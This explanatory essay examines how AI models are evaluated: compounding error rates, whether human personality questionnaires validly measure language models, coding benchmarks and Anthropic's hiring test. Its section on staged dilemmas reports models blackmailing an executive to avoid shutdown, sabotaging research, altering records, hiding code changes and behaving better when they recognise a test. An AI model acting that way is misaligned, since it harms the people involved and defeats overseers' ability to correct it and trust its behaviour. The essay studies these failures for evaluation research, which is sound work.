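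Much of the drop for the best models follows from the stricter rule, because a model with 97% accuracy and random errors gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also selected for questions that models tend to get wrong, so even the 97% understates how often these models answer ordinary easy questions correctly. They define an elementary task as one that most people can do, but people may not get it right every time. Someone counting the mugs in a crowded photograph sixteen times might well miscount once.

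Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols, since it doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. Whether this is an auxiliary problem depends on what the tester wants to know. Misreading a diagram reveals little about how well a model can do geometry, but perception is the ability that matters for a model that reads gauges in a factory.

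### When one failure matters

The exam separates what a model can do at its best from what it does dependably. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will be right at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and every time with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.9 and four tries, these are 99.99% and 66%. One correct answer in several tries is enough for an open mathematical problem, but a company that lets a model pay invoices without review needs it to be right every time.

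A single failure is weak evidence about either figure, especially when it comes from a screenshot posted because it was funny. If the error comes and goes when the tester repeats or rewords the question, a vote among several answers may fix it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of a model only the current position, and repeated the question until one answer was several votes ahead. By their formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right would finish the puzzle about a third of the time if each answer needed a three-vote lead, and 99% of the time if it needed a four-vote lead.

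Voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in a puzzle where two rows of checkers swap places. Models handled most moves almost perfectly, but on a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the error. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one helped the models notice upcoming problems. The hard positions also mostly differed between models, so a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes.

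A repeatable failure on an easy question therefore matters if the job includes similar cases and nobody will check the output. It matters more if later steps build on the wrong answer or if someone could exploit the weakness. For example, a model that always misreads a certain style of handwritten 7 is a poor choice for processing cheques, even if it has proved many theorems.

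## Whether questions about character measure the same thing in AI models

Unlike a request to count coffee mugs, a personality questionnaire has no right answers. If a job applicant strongly agrees with "I finish what I start", the employer can judge the answer only by how other people responded and what such answers have predicted in the past. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models and describe the models as, for example, agreeable or anxious. These descriptions are justified only if a model's answers depend on its character in the way a person's do.

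Most of this research uses the Big Five, five traits psychologists use to describe personality. They are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel other negative emotions). Respondents rate statements such as "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

### Measurement invariance

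Psychologists face a similar problem when they take a questionnaire from one group of people to another, for example by translating it. They check for *measurement invariance*, the property that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a standard model of how someone answers one question:

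X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the answer to question *i*, and ξ is the respondent's level of the trait. The loading λ_i is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α_i is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

Suppose that ξ is extraversion, measured in standard deviations from the human average, and that for people the statement "I am talkative" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. The expected answer is 3 for the average person and 3.8 for someone one standard deviation more extraverted.

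If the loading is also 0.8 for language models, a gap of 0.8 points between two models means the same difference in extraversion as it would between two people. Researchers can then compare models with each other and test whether extraversion correlates with the same things in models as in people. They still can't compare a model with a person, or the two groups' averages, unless the intercepts are also equal. If models agree with statements more readily, their intercept might be 3.8, and a model of average extraversion would look like an unusually outgoing person. If the loading were zero for models, their answers would contain no information about extraversion.

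The psychologist William Meredith gave the full condition in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the whole set of a respondent's answers, g is the respondent's group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. The condition means that once a tester knows a respondent's level of the trait, learning their group should not change the tester's predictions about their answers. This is stricter than equal loadings and intercepts, because the errors must also have the same distribution in each group.

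Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so researchers often check thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the level of the trait at which respondents switch from one answer to the next, such as from 3 to 4. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) treats equal intercepts or thresholds, not just equal loadings, as the minimum for comparing human and model scores.

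A failed check doesn't show whether the questions are unsuitable for models or models have no trait that corresponds to human extraversion. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call the second issue construct equivalence and consider it especially fundamental for AI.

### A model that always answers 4

Some people agree with almost anything, so questionnaire designers usually include *reverse-scored* statements, such as "I am quiet" in a test of extraversion. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the answer to a reversed statement from 6, so that a high number always means more of the trait. The table shows how this works for a test with five ordinary and five reversed statements.

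| Respondent | Answer to each ordinary statement | Answer to each reversed statement | Reversed answer after scoring | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Person in the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model that always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The model that always answers 4 has agreed both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Any constant answer would have given it the same average of 3, which is close to an ordinary person's. In one large human sample, average scores on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model can score near the human average without its answers depending on what the statements mean. Sühr and colleagues conclude that "human-like" average scores show little, because a study could hardly have failed to find them.

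Real models show this pattern to some degree. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-statement test to three models and compared them with about a million people who had taken it online. They measured *agree bias* by subtracting the average score on reversed statements from the average score on ordinary ones. The model that always answers 4 would have a bias of 2, while people average close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5, which almost nobody in the human sample matched.

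Newer models have the same problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, on a 300-statement test. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, average answers to the ordinary and reversed statements about neuroticism correlated at −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed they worry also tended to agree they keep calm.

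If ρ is this correlation, a general habit of choosing high or low answers accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, that share was 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models.

These percentages describe how respondents differ from each other. They would also be high if models had only a modest tendency to agree but nearly identical characters, which is plausible when so many developers are trying to build a helpful assistant. The result is therefore strong evidence that the questionnaire distinguishes poorly between models, but weaker evidence that a given model's score is very inaccurate. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

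Training models to please users doesn't fully explain the bias either. Some models leaned towards agreeing with everything and others towards disagreeing.

### Looking for the Big Five in models' answers

The Big Five came from patterns in people's answers. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, so factor analysis groups those statements together. If models have the same traits, their answers should form the same groups.

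Sühr and colleagues looked for these groups in 2023 with a newer 60-statement test. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, but each model gave nearly the same answers every time. So the researchers had each model answer as 100 invented people, each described in a short *persona* that might mention being vegan or loving to hike. The answers did not form five clean groups for any of the three models.

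They also measured how well the human pattern fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is acceptable. The ranges cover tests given with each statement in a new conversation and tests given with all the statements in one.

| Respondents | Each trait as a single factor | Each trait with three parts | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
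| GPT-4 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.53–0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.39 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.29–0.32 |

People don't reach 0.95 either, and GPT-4 does almost as well as they do in the first column. The difference is clearest in the middle column, where splitting extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy brings the human answers close to an acceptable fit but makes GPT-4's fit worse. The human figure in the last column is only a rough guide because it comes from a different questionnaire. A hundred personas is also a small sample for 60 statements, which alone would lower the models' figures somewhat.

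The researchers did not compare loadings because the human pattern fitted so badly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared loadings between human participants and models that stood in for them, and found that several statements, but not all, had different loadings in the two groups.

The models in the 2023 study seemed reliable by the usual measure, with scores between 0.70 and 0.94, but a habit of agreeing can produce such scores by itself. If one model answers 4 to everything and another answers 2, every pair of ordinary statements will correlate perfectly across the two, making the test seem very consistent. Meyer and colleagues confirmed this on 29 tests of personality and risk-taking. When models took them, tests with few or no reversed statements seemed highly consistent, but those with half their statements reversed showed almost no consistency. The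 correlation between the share of reversed statements and apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

### The case for valid scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the other side. They gave 18 models two Big Five tests in 1,250 versions each, combining 50 personas with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answers. If a test measures extraversion, its extraversion scores should correlate more with the other test's extraversion scores than with scores for the other four traits.

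Models with no training in following instructions failed, with correlations near zero between the two tests. The larger models with such training did well. For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, while scores for different traits correlated clearly less. A habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern, because it would affect all five traits in the same way.

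Two questionnaires could agree without reflecting behaviour, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts. The prompts described a personality with a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

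The result shows that a questionnaire can measure which character a model is playing, and that the model plays it consistently across two quite different tasks. It does not show that questionnaires predict a model's behaviour better than they predict a person's. The prompt specified how extraverted the model should be, and both the answers and the posts followed that instruction. The instructed levels also covered a wider range than most groups of people do, which raises correlations, just as hiring only the best applicants lowers them.

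The findings of Serapio-García's team conflict less with those of Meyer and colleagues than they seem to. Serapio-García's team compared roles played by one model, while Meyer's compared models with no assigned role. A test that detects large differences between roles may still miss small differences between models. The first study is useful to someone who wants a chatbot to play a cheerful guide, while the second is more relevant to choosing between two assistants as their developers released them.

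Some results for models playing roles still conflict. Sühr and colleagues took their personas from Serapio-García's study but found no five-factor structure. They suggest that the 300-statement test may work better than their shorter one, or that Google's models may be better at imitating a varied population. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), which Serapio-García co-wrote, also failed to recover the Big Five from at least one set of model answers. When GPT-3.5 answered as different personas, the human pattern seemed to fit about as well as it does for people, but the paper treats this as misleading because the data were poor and the loadings low.

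### What models report and what they do

Employers use personality tests to predict how applicants will behave. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined whether scales of sexism, racism and moral values predict behaviour in 17 models. They paired each scale with a task in which the same attitude might show. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words linked to gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

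The scales passed some of the usual checks. Models' answers were about as stable as people's when the researchers reworded the statements, and models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But the answers were much less stable when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

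The scores did not predict behaviour. They correlated weakly or negatively with the moral advice. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models with the lowest scores tended to show the most bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth, which can count against candidates for senior jobs.

The mismatch may arise partly because the two measures cover different things. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" is obviously a test for sexism, and developers train models to reject it, but nothing about a reference letter signals such a test. A person could also easily praise a woman's warmth without believing that women want to control men. The study used one task for each attitude and didn't ask any people to do the tasks, so it can't show how much better the scales would have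 predicted human behaviour, but it does show that the letters need checking even when a model's score is low.

The trouble may be that these scales ask about human attitudes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These groups reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and their reliability was at least 0.93.

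Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated some of the replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all of the replies.

| Trait | Model's own answers vs. people's ratings | People's ratings vs. language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
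| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The second column shows that the models differed in ways that observers could agree on, but the models' own answers barely correlated with those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Unreliable ratings can't explain the mismatch, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. With only 25 models, the correlation for any one trait is uncertain, and the 0.40 for verbosity could be due to chance. The average correlation is more certain, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

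These questions don't use human concepts, so the use of such concepts can't fully explain the earlier failures. A test can also be very reliable and still fail to predict behaviour. Contreras warns against trying to fix this by checking self-reports against ratings by other language models. For responsiveness, the models' own answers correlated 0.53 with those ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who relied on the language models' ratings alone would have thought that the questionnaire worked.

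### Whether to stop giving AI human tests

In their 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and build new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. The scoring of a psychological test depends on how a particular population answered its questions. Many of the questions also assume a body or a social life. For example, a model can rate the statement "I like to go to parties" without ever having been to one.

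The argument extends to tests of ability. The MMLU exam questions include 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight. A developer who trains a model on legal questions will raise its score, but it would be odd to call the model more intelligent. Sühr and colleagues object to treating such a score as a measurement of a trait like intelligence without evidence that it works the same way in every model, though they don't object to using it to rank models.

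One reply is that the questionnaires may fail because of how researchers give them. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 is an unusual task for a system built to write text, and *FATE-5* (2026) notes that switching to a choice between two statements can substantially change a model's apparent personality. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes studies of personal values in which ordinary questionnaires gave patterns that made no theoretical sense. When researchers inferred the values from the models' free writing instead, they largely recovered the structure that psychologists expect from people.

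Small format changes don't seem to be enough. Meyer and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings, including reversed answer scales and showing the earlier questions, and apparent consistency depended on reversed statements in all of them. Using free text is a bigger change, and the evidence for it is more promising. But researchers who use it concede much of the case against questionnaires, because they are observing what the model writes for signs of its values instead of asking it about itself.

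Dropping human tests would not solve the problem by itself. Contreras's new questionnaire drew its questions from the behaviour of models and still didn't predict that behaviour. Test designers also have to decide what counts as a respondent, because invariance is a claim about populations, and researchers haven't agreed whether a model is one respondent or many possible personas.

Serapio-García argues in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that rules about AI personality are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring. Sühr and colleagues would presumably agree. Both sides accept that a test needs validation before anyone relies on it, but they differ on whether human questionnaires are a good place to start. For a model's default character, the evidence so far favours starting with samples of its behaviour.

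### Applicants who know what the employer wants

Job applicants can prepare for a personality test without seeing a copy, because an employer would obviously like them to agree with "I am always prepared" and disagree with "I leave my belongings around". Psychologists call the tendency to give flattering answers *social desirability bias*, and call it faking when it is deliberate.

If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, the employer could still rank them correctly. In the measurement model, the intercept would rise and the loading would stay the same, so only comparisons with people who had no job at stake would be biased. The ranking becomes less accurate when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because the employer then hires partly for willingness to exaggerate.

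Reversed statements don't correct for answers chosen to make a good impression. Someone who wants to seem calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would. For the same reason, the formula that Meyer and colleagues use to separate traits from a habit of agreeing would count desirable answers as part of the trait.

Models also tend to give socially desirable answers. Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that this tendency shifted answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations and was stronger in more capable models. A shift of that size would move an average person ahead of about 88% of the population.

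This can happen without the model intending it. Developers train a model to produce text that people approve of, including text about itself. Contreras suggests that this training can teach the model to give a coherent description of a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match. An employer can hope that an applicant with no reason to impress anyone will answer frankly, but a model's training shapes its answers whether or not anything is at stake.

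### What staged dilemmas show

Testers who distrust self-reports can put a model in a difficult situation and watch what it does. In one Anthropic test, a model handles a fictional company's email, which shows that the company is about to shut the model down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

The scenario may have exposed a willingness to do harm that ordinary conversations had not brought out. A sceptic could answer that the model was only continuing a story, because an AI, a secret and a deadline are typical of thrillers, in which the AI usually does something terrible.

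Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found some support for the story explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, so its safety training seemed to be tied partly to the character called Claude.

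If the dramatic setting causes the behaviour, the rate of blackmail in the scenario is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in an ordinary office. A model that acts out a thriller while it controls a real email account can still do damage, though, and real companies sometimes have affairs, secrets and deadlines too.

Good behaviour in a staged scene is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, as a job applicant does in a role-play in front of an assessor. Neither kind of result can settle the question without evidence from settings that don't look like tests.

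Anthropic has since looked for failures in simulated workplaces and found problems including altered records and a hidden code change. It presents these cases as examples that help developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This modest claim is reasonable, because a single case can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

### Training on the test

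When a model fails a staged dilemma, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They measured how often it took the harmful option in scenes that involved blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Approximate size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI refuses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
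| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* has a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million tokens | near zero |

Thousands of examples of refusing almost the same temptation made surprisingly little difference. Examples that included good reasons worked much better, and the larger set of these nearly solved the problem, judging by the staged dilemmas alone.

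The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on the advice conversations improved the audit results and training on cases like the test did not, even though the advice conversations look much less like the test. In them, the model only talks to someone and never has to decide its own fate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on staged dilemmas, shows the same gap between the test and other situations. It almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

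In the measurement model's terms, training on similar cases had changed the intercept for one type of question and left the trait mostly unchanged. Coaching on an ability test can do the same, but the consequences are worse here because a developer who trains on the test loses a way to detect the problem while most of the problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tests well away from the training data.

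The advice result comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the researchers can't fully explain it. The audit covers a limited range of situations, and a developer could train on those too. Still, improvement on a test that looks nothing like the training is much better evidence of a change in character than improvement on a test that closely resembles it.

One result in the study is more favourable to self-reports. Kutasov and colleagues trained several experimental models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. The models that gave better answers to open questions about their values also chose blackmail less often. This resembles Serapio-García's finding about personas, because in both cases the researchers had changed the answers and the behaviour together. The result doesn't show that self-reports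 would reveal which of two companies' models is safer. Even a single model's answers depended on the wording, and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks instead of what "you" think.

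## From the interview test to the job

A model's behaviour in simulated work seems to be a better guide to its character than what it says about itself, and skill can be tested through work too. If coloured grids seem unlikely to reveal much about programming ability, a tester can set a programming task instead. With people, however, work samples predict job performance only about as well as ability tests do. Software is the best field for seeing whether testing the work directly helps with AI, because models have taken programming tests that resemble the job to varying degrees, from interview exercises to repairs in real projects.

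### Interview exercises and real repairs

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 passed simulated coding interviews. The exercises in such interviews are short, specify exactly what the program must do, and don't depend on any other code. An interviewer who saw a person pass would assume that the person could also make a simple repair to a larger program.

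Later that year, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on such repairs. It paired 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects with the project's code as it stood before each fix. A model succeeded if its change passed the tests that came with the human fix and didn't break anything that had worked before. Claude 2, the best model, solved just under 2% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 1.3%.

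Part of this drop may come from demands that the interviews didn't make. An average project had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, far more than GPT-4 could read at once. A simple search program therefore chose which files to show it, and at one common setting the program missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. The models couldn't open other files or run the code. They also had to write their changes in a strict format, and only 27% of GPT-4's answers could be inserted into the project. A human engineer would also struggle to make a repair from a few files, often the wrong ones, with no chance to test it.

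When the researchers showed the models little more than the lines around the necessary change, GPT-4's success rate rose to 3.4%. The extra obstacles clearly mattered, but most of the failures remained after the researchers removed the biggest one. Whatever the exact mix of causes, an employer in 2023 would have been badly wrong to infer from the interview that GPT-4 could maintain software.

### What passing a realistic test means

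Models now work as agents that can open files, run tests and try again, and their scores have risen greatly. By February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked for fairness, was 80.9%. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score.

One reason was contamination. The leading models could recite details of some problems or their solutions, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description. The faulty problems make up about 82,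 or 16%, of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would have trouble getting far above 84%.

OpenAI recommended a harder set called SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score there had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the top model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs and others rejected correct ones, so the score was probably too high on some tasks and too low on others.

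Even a sound test checks only whether the code works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

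That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR would therefore count a 34% approval rate for a model as 50%. The models also had just one attempt, whereas human contributors get comments and revise, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and current models may well do better.

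The 68% acceptance rate means that maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that had once been good enough. Hiring research has likewise found that supervisors disagree about the same worker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews other findings that suggest acceptance is an unreliable measure of quality. In a study of 659,501 proposed changes, a contributor's social connection to the maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Another study found that projects accept most changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that people revise nearly half of the accepted changes first. A third found that acceptance is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

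Some newer benchmarks are also meant to score quality. The programmer Dan Luu examined one of them, Senior SWE-Bench, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. A solution counts as "tasteful" only if it is less than twice as long as the reference solution and meets several other conditions. In one task, the reference solution replaced a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same repair but spread it over several lines for readability, and failed. A language model judges some of the other conditions. When Luu had it grade the same solutions ten more times, its judgment of taste differed from the official one 23% of the time.

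Luu's other complaint, that the tasks come from other people's work, applies to any realistic test. DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, consists of 113 substantial, realistic programming tasks, but Luu thought that perhaps only one resembled anything he had done in the past year.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic built a work sample to test job applicants. Its designer, Tristan Hume, describes what happened to it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). In late 2023 the company was short of performance engineers, who rewrite programs to run faster on the specialised chips used for AI. A post on Twitter attracted more promising candidates than the staff could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a test that candidates could do at home.

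Candidates received a slow program and a simulated chip to run it on. The chip could carry out several operations at once, as real AI chips can, and candidates had to rearrange the program to keep all of the chip's parts busy. Their score was the number of clock cycles the program took, so lower was better. *CORAL* (2026), a research project that later used the same test on AI agents, gives the starting program's time as about 147,734 cycles. Good solutions take fewer than 2,000.

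Hume wanted the test to resemble the job. Candidates had four hours, worked in their own software with nobody watching, and could use AI tools as they would at work. They didn't need to know anything about AI, because Hume thought people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics later. He also avoided problems that depend on a single insight, and made the task so deep that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. These two choices gave candidates dozens of chances to save cycles, which should have made the scores more reliable than those from a single riddle.

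About 1,000 candidates completed the test over the next year and a half, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume says it "proved predictive". One early candidate scored far above everyone else, began improving programs as soon as he arrived, and worked around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from university and had little on their CVs, but had done well on the test.

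This is better evidence than a company usually publishes about its interviews, but it can't show how well the test predicted job performance. Suppose Anthropic had hired the top 50 of 1,000 candidates on this test alone, and that its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, like those of a typical work sample. About four of the 50 would still be among the best 2% of the whole pool at the job, so even an ordinary test would produce a few outstanding hires. Anthropic also can't know how the rejected candidates would have done.

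### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone's four-hour result. He found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour slots were hard to schedule.

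The second version lasted several months. When Hume gave it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the model reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, but not how to get there, and it found the trick. After two hours it had matched the best human result for that time limit, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

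Hume didn't want to ban AI tools, since engineers use them at work. He also rejected asking candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. People spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so a candidate who tried to direct Claude would always be catching up with what it had already done.

His first replacement was another realistic problem, based on one of his harder optimisations at Anthropic. The task was to rearrange a table of data inside a chip without creating bottlenecks in its memory. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data, which Hume hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to rule that out. The model then got stuck, but it found the best solution once he let it think for longer. In hindsight Hume blamed his choice of problem. Engineers have struggled with this kind of rearrangement on many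 types of chip, so Claude had plenty of their experience to draw on.

For his second attempt, Hume gave up on realism and took inspiration from Zachtronics games, in which players write programs for imaginary machines with very few instructions. In one game, a chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers, so players end up keeping information in odd places, such as the position the program has reached. Hume wrote a set of similar puzzles to be solved in as few instructions as possible. He provided no tools for finding mistakes, because deciding whether to build some was part of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and his colleagues confirmed that people could still beat it on the set.

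### Later results on the original test

Anthropic then released the original task publicly. Hume gave the results for the Claude models up to Opus 4.5. The investment firm Paradigm, which runs a public leaderboard, lists later results in its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*.

| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours, with extra computation | 2,164 |
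| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, with extra computation | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Much more than 2 hours, with extra computation | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, with extra computation | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, in an improved setup | 1,363 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours, one attempt | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours of repeated improvement | 1,404 |
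| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours, one attempt | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours, one attempt | 999 |

The result in the second row is about equal to the best human result in two hours. In January 2026, the best person given unlimited time was still well ahead of every Claude model, but Hume didn't publish that person's score, so we can't tell whether Fable 5 has passed it. Paradigm warns that each of its figures comes from a single run that may not be repeatable. People had also been discussing the task in public for months by then, and Fable 5 may have learned some of their tricks in training.

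How testers score these results also matters. *CORAL* uses a linear scale from 0 for the starting program to 1 for a program that runs in 1,363 cycles. On that scale, Opus 4 scores 0.995 with 2,164 cycles and Opus 4.5 scores 0.997 with 1,790. The gap is easy to miss, but the difference between those two models forced Anthropic to redesign its hiring test.

### Why stranger puzzles separated people better

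A test can rank candidates only if their scores reflect differences between them. If everyone submits what Claude wrote, the scores differ only by luck and can't predict who will do the job well, however closely the test resembles it. Claude couldn't solve the Zachtronics puzzles, so the scores depended on the candidates again. Hume says the original test worked "because it resembled real work" and its replacement works "because it simulates novel work".

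The realistic test had also become less like the job. A two-hour optimisation exercise was a fair sample of the engineers' work in 2024, but by 2026 it mostly covered work that people no longer needed to do. Claude now does much of the routine optimisation at Anthropic, and Hume describes the engineers' days as tough debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly, and simplifying code that Claude wrote.

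It's less certain that the puzzles predict who will do the remaining part well. Hume reports that scores were consistent with the quality of candidates' earlier work and that one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate. That is encouraging, but he gives no figures, and no one hired on the puzzles had been in the job for long. Candidates who play Zachtronics games for fun may also have an advantage, and he had wanted to keep that kind of special knowledge out of the original test.

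The two tests would have been poor guides if Claude Opus 4.5 had been the applicant. Its take-home result would have matched that of the best candidate Anthropic had ever seen, yet the company still needed to hire engineers. The puzzles would have marked it as a weak candidate, although it was already doing a good deal of the team's work. People who can solve strange puzzles also seem to handle everyday optimisation well, so Anthropic can use one skill to predict the other. Claude was much better at everyday optimisation than at the puzzles because it had read far more about it.

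That gap may not last. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how its later models do on the puzzles, but models released since then have mastered unfamiliar games without instructions. Hume also wondered how long his new test would survive.

### When a person has to use the answer

Most tests of a model leave out the person who will use it. In a trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues found that language models identified medical conditions well when the researchers gave them a written case directly, but members of the public who consulted the models about such cases did not.

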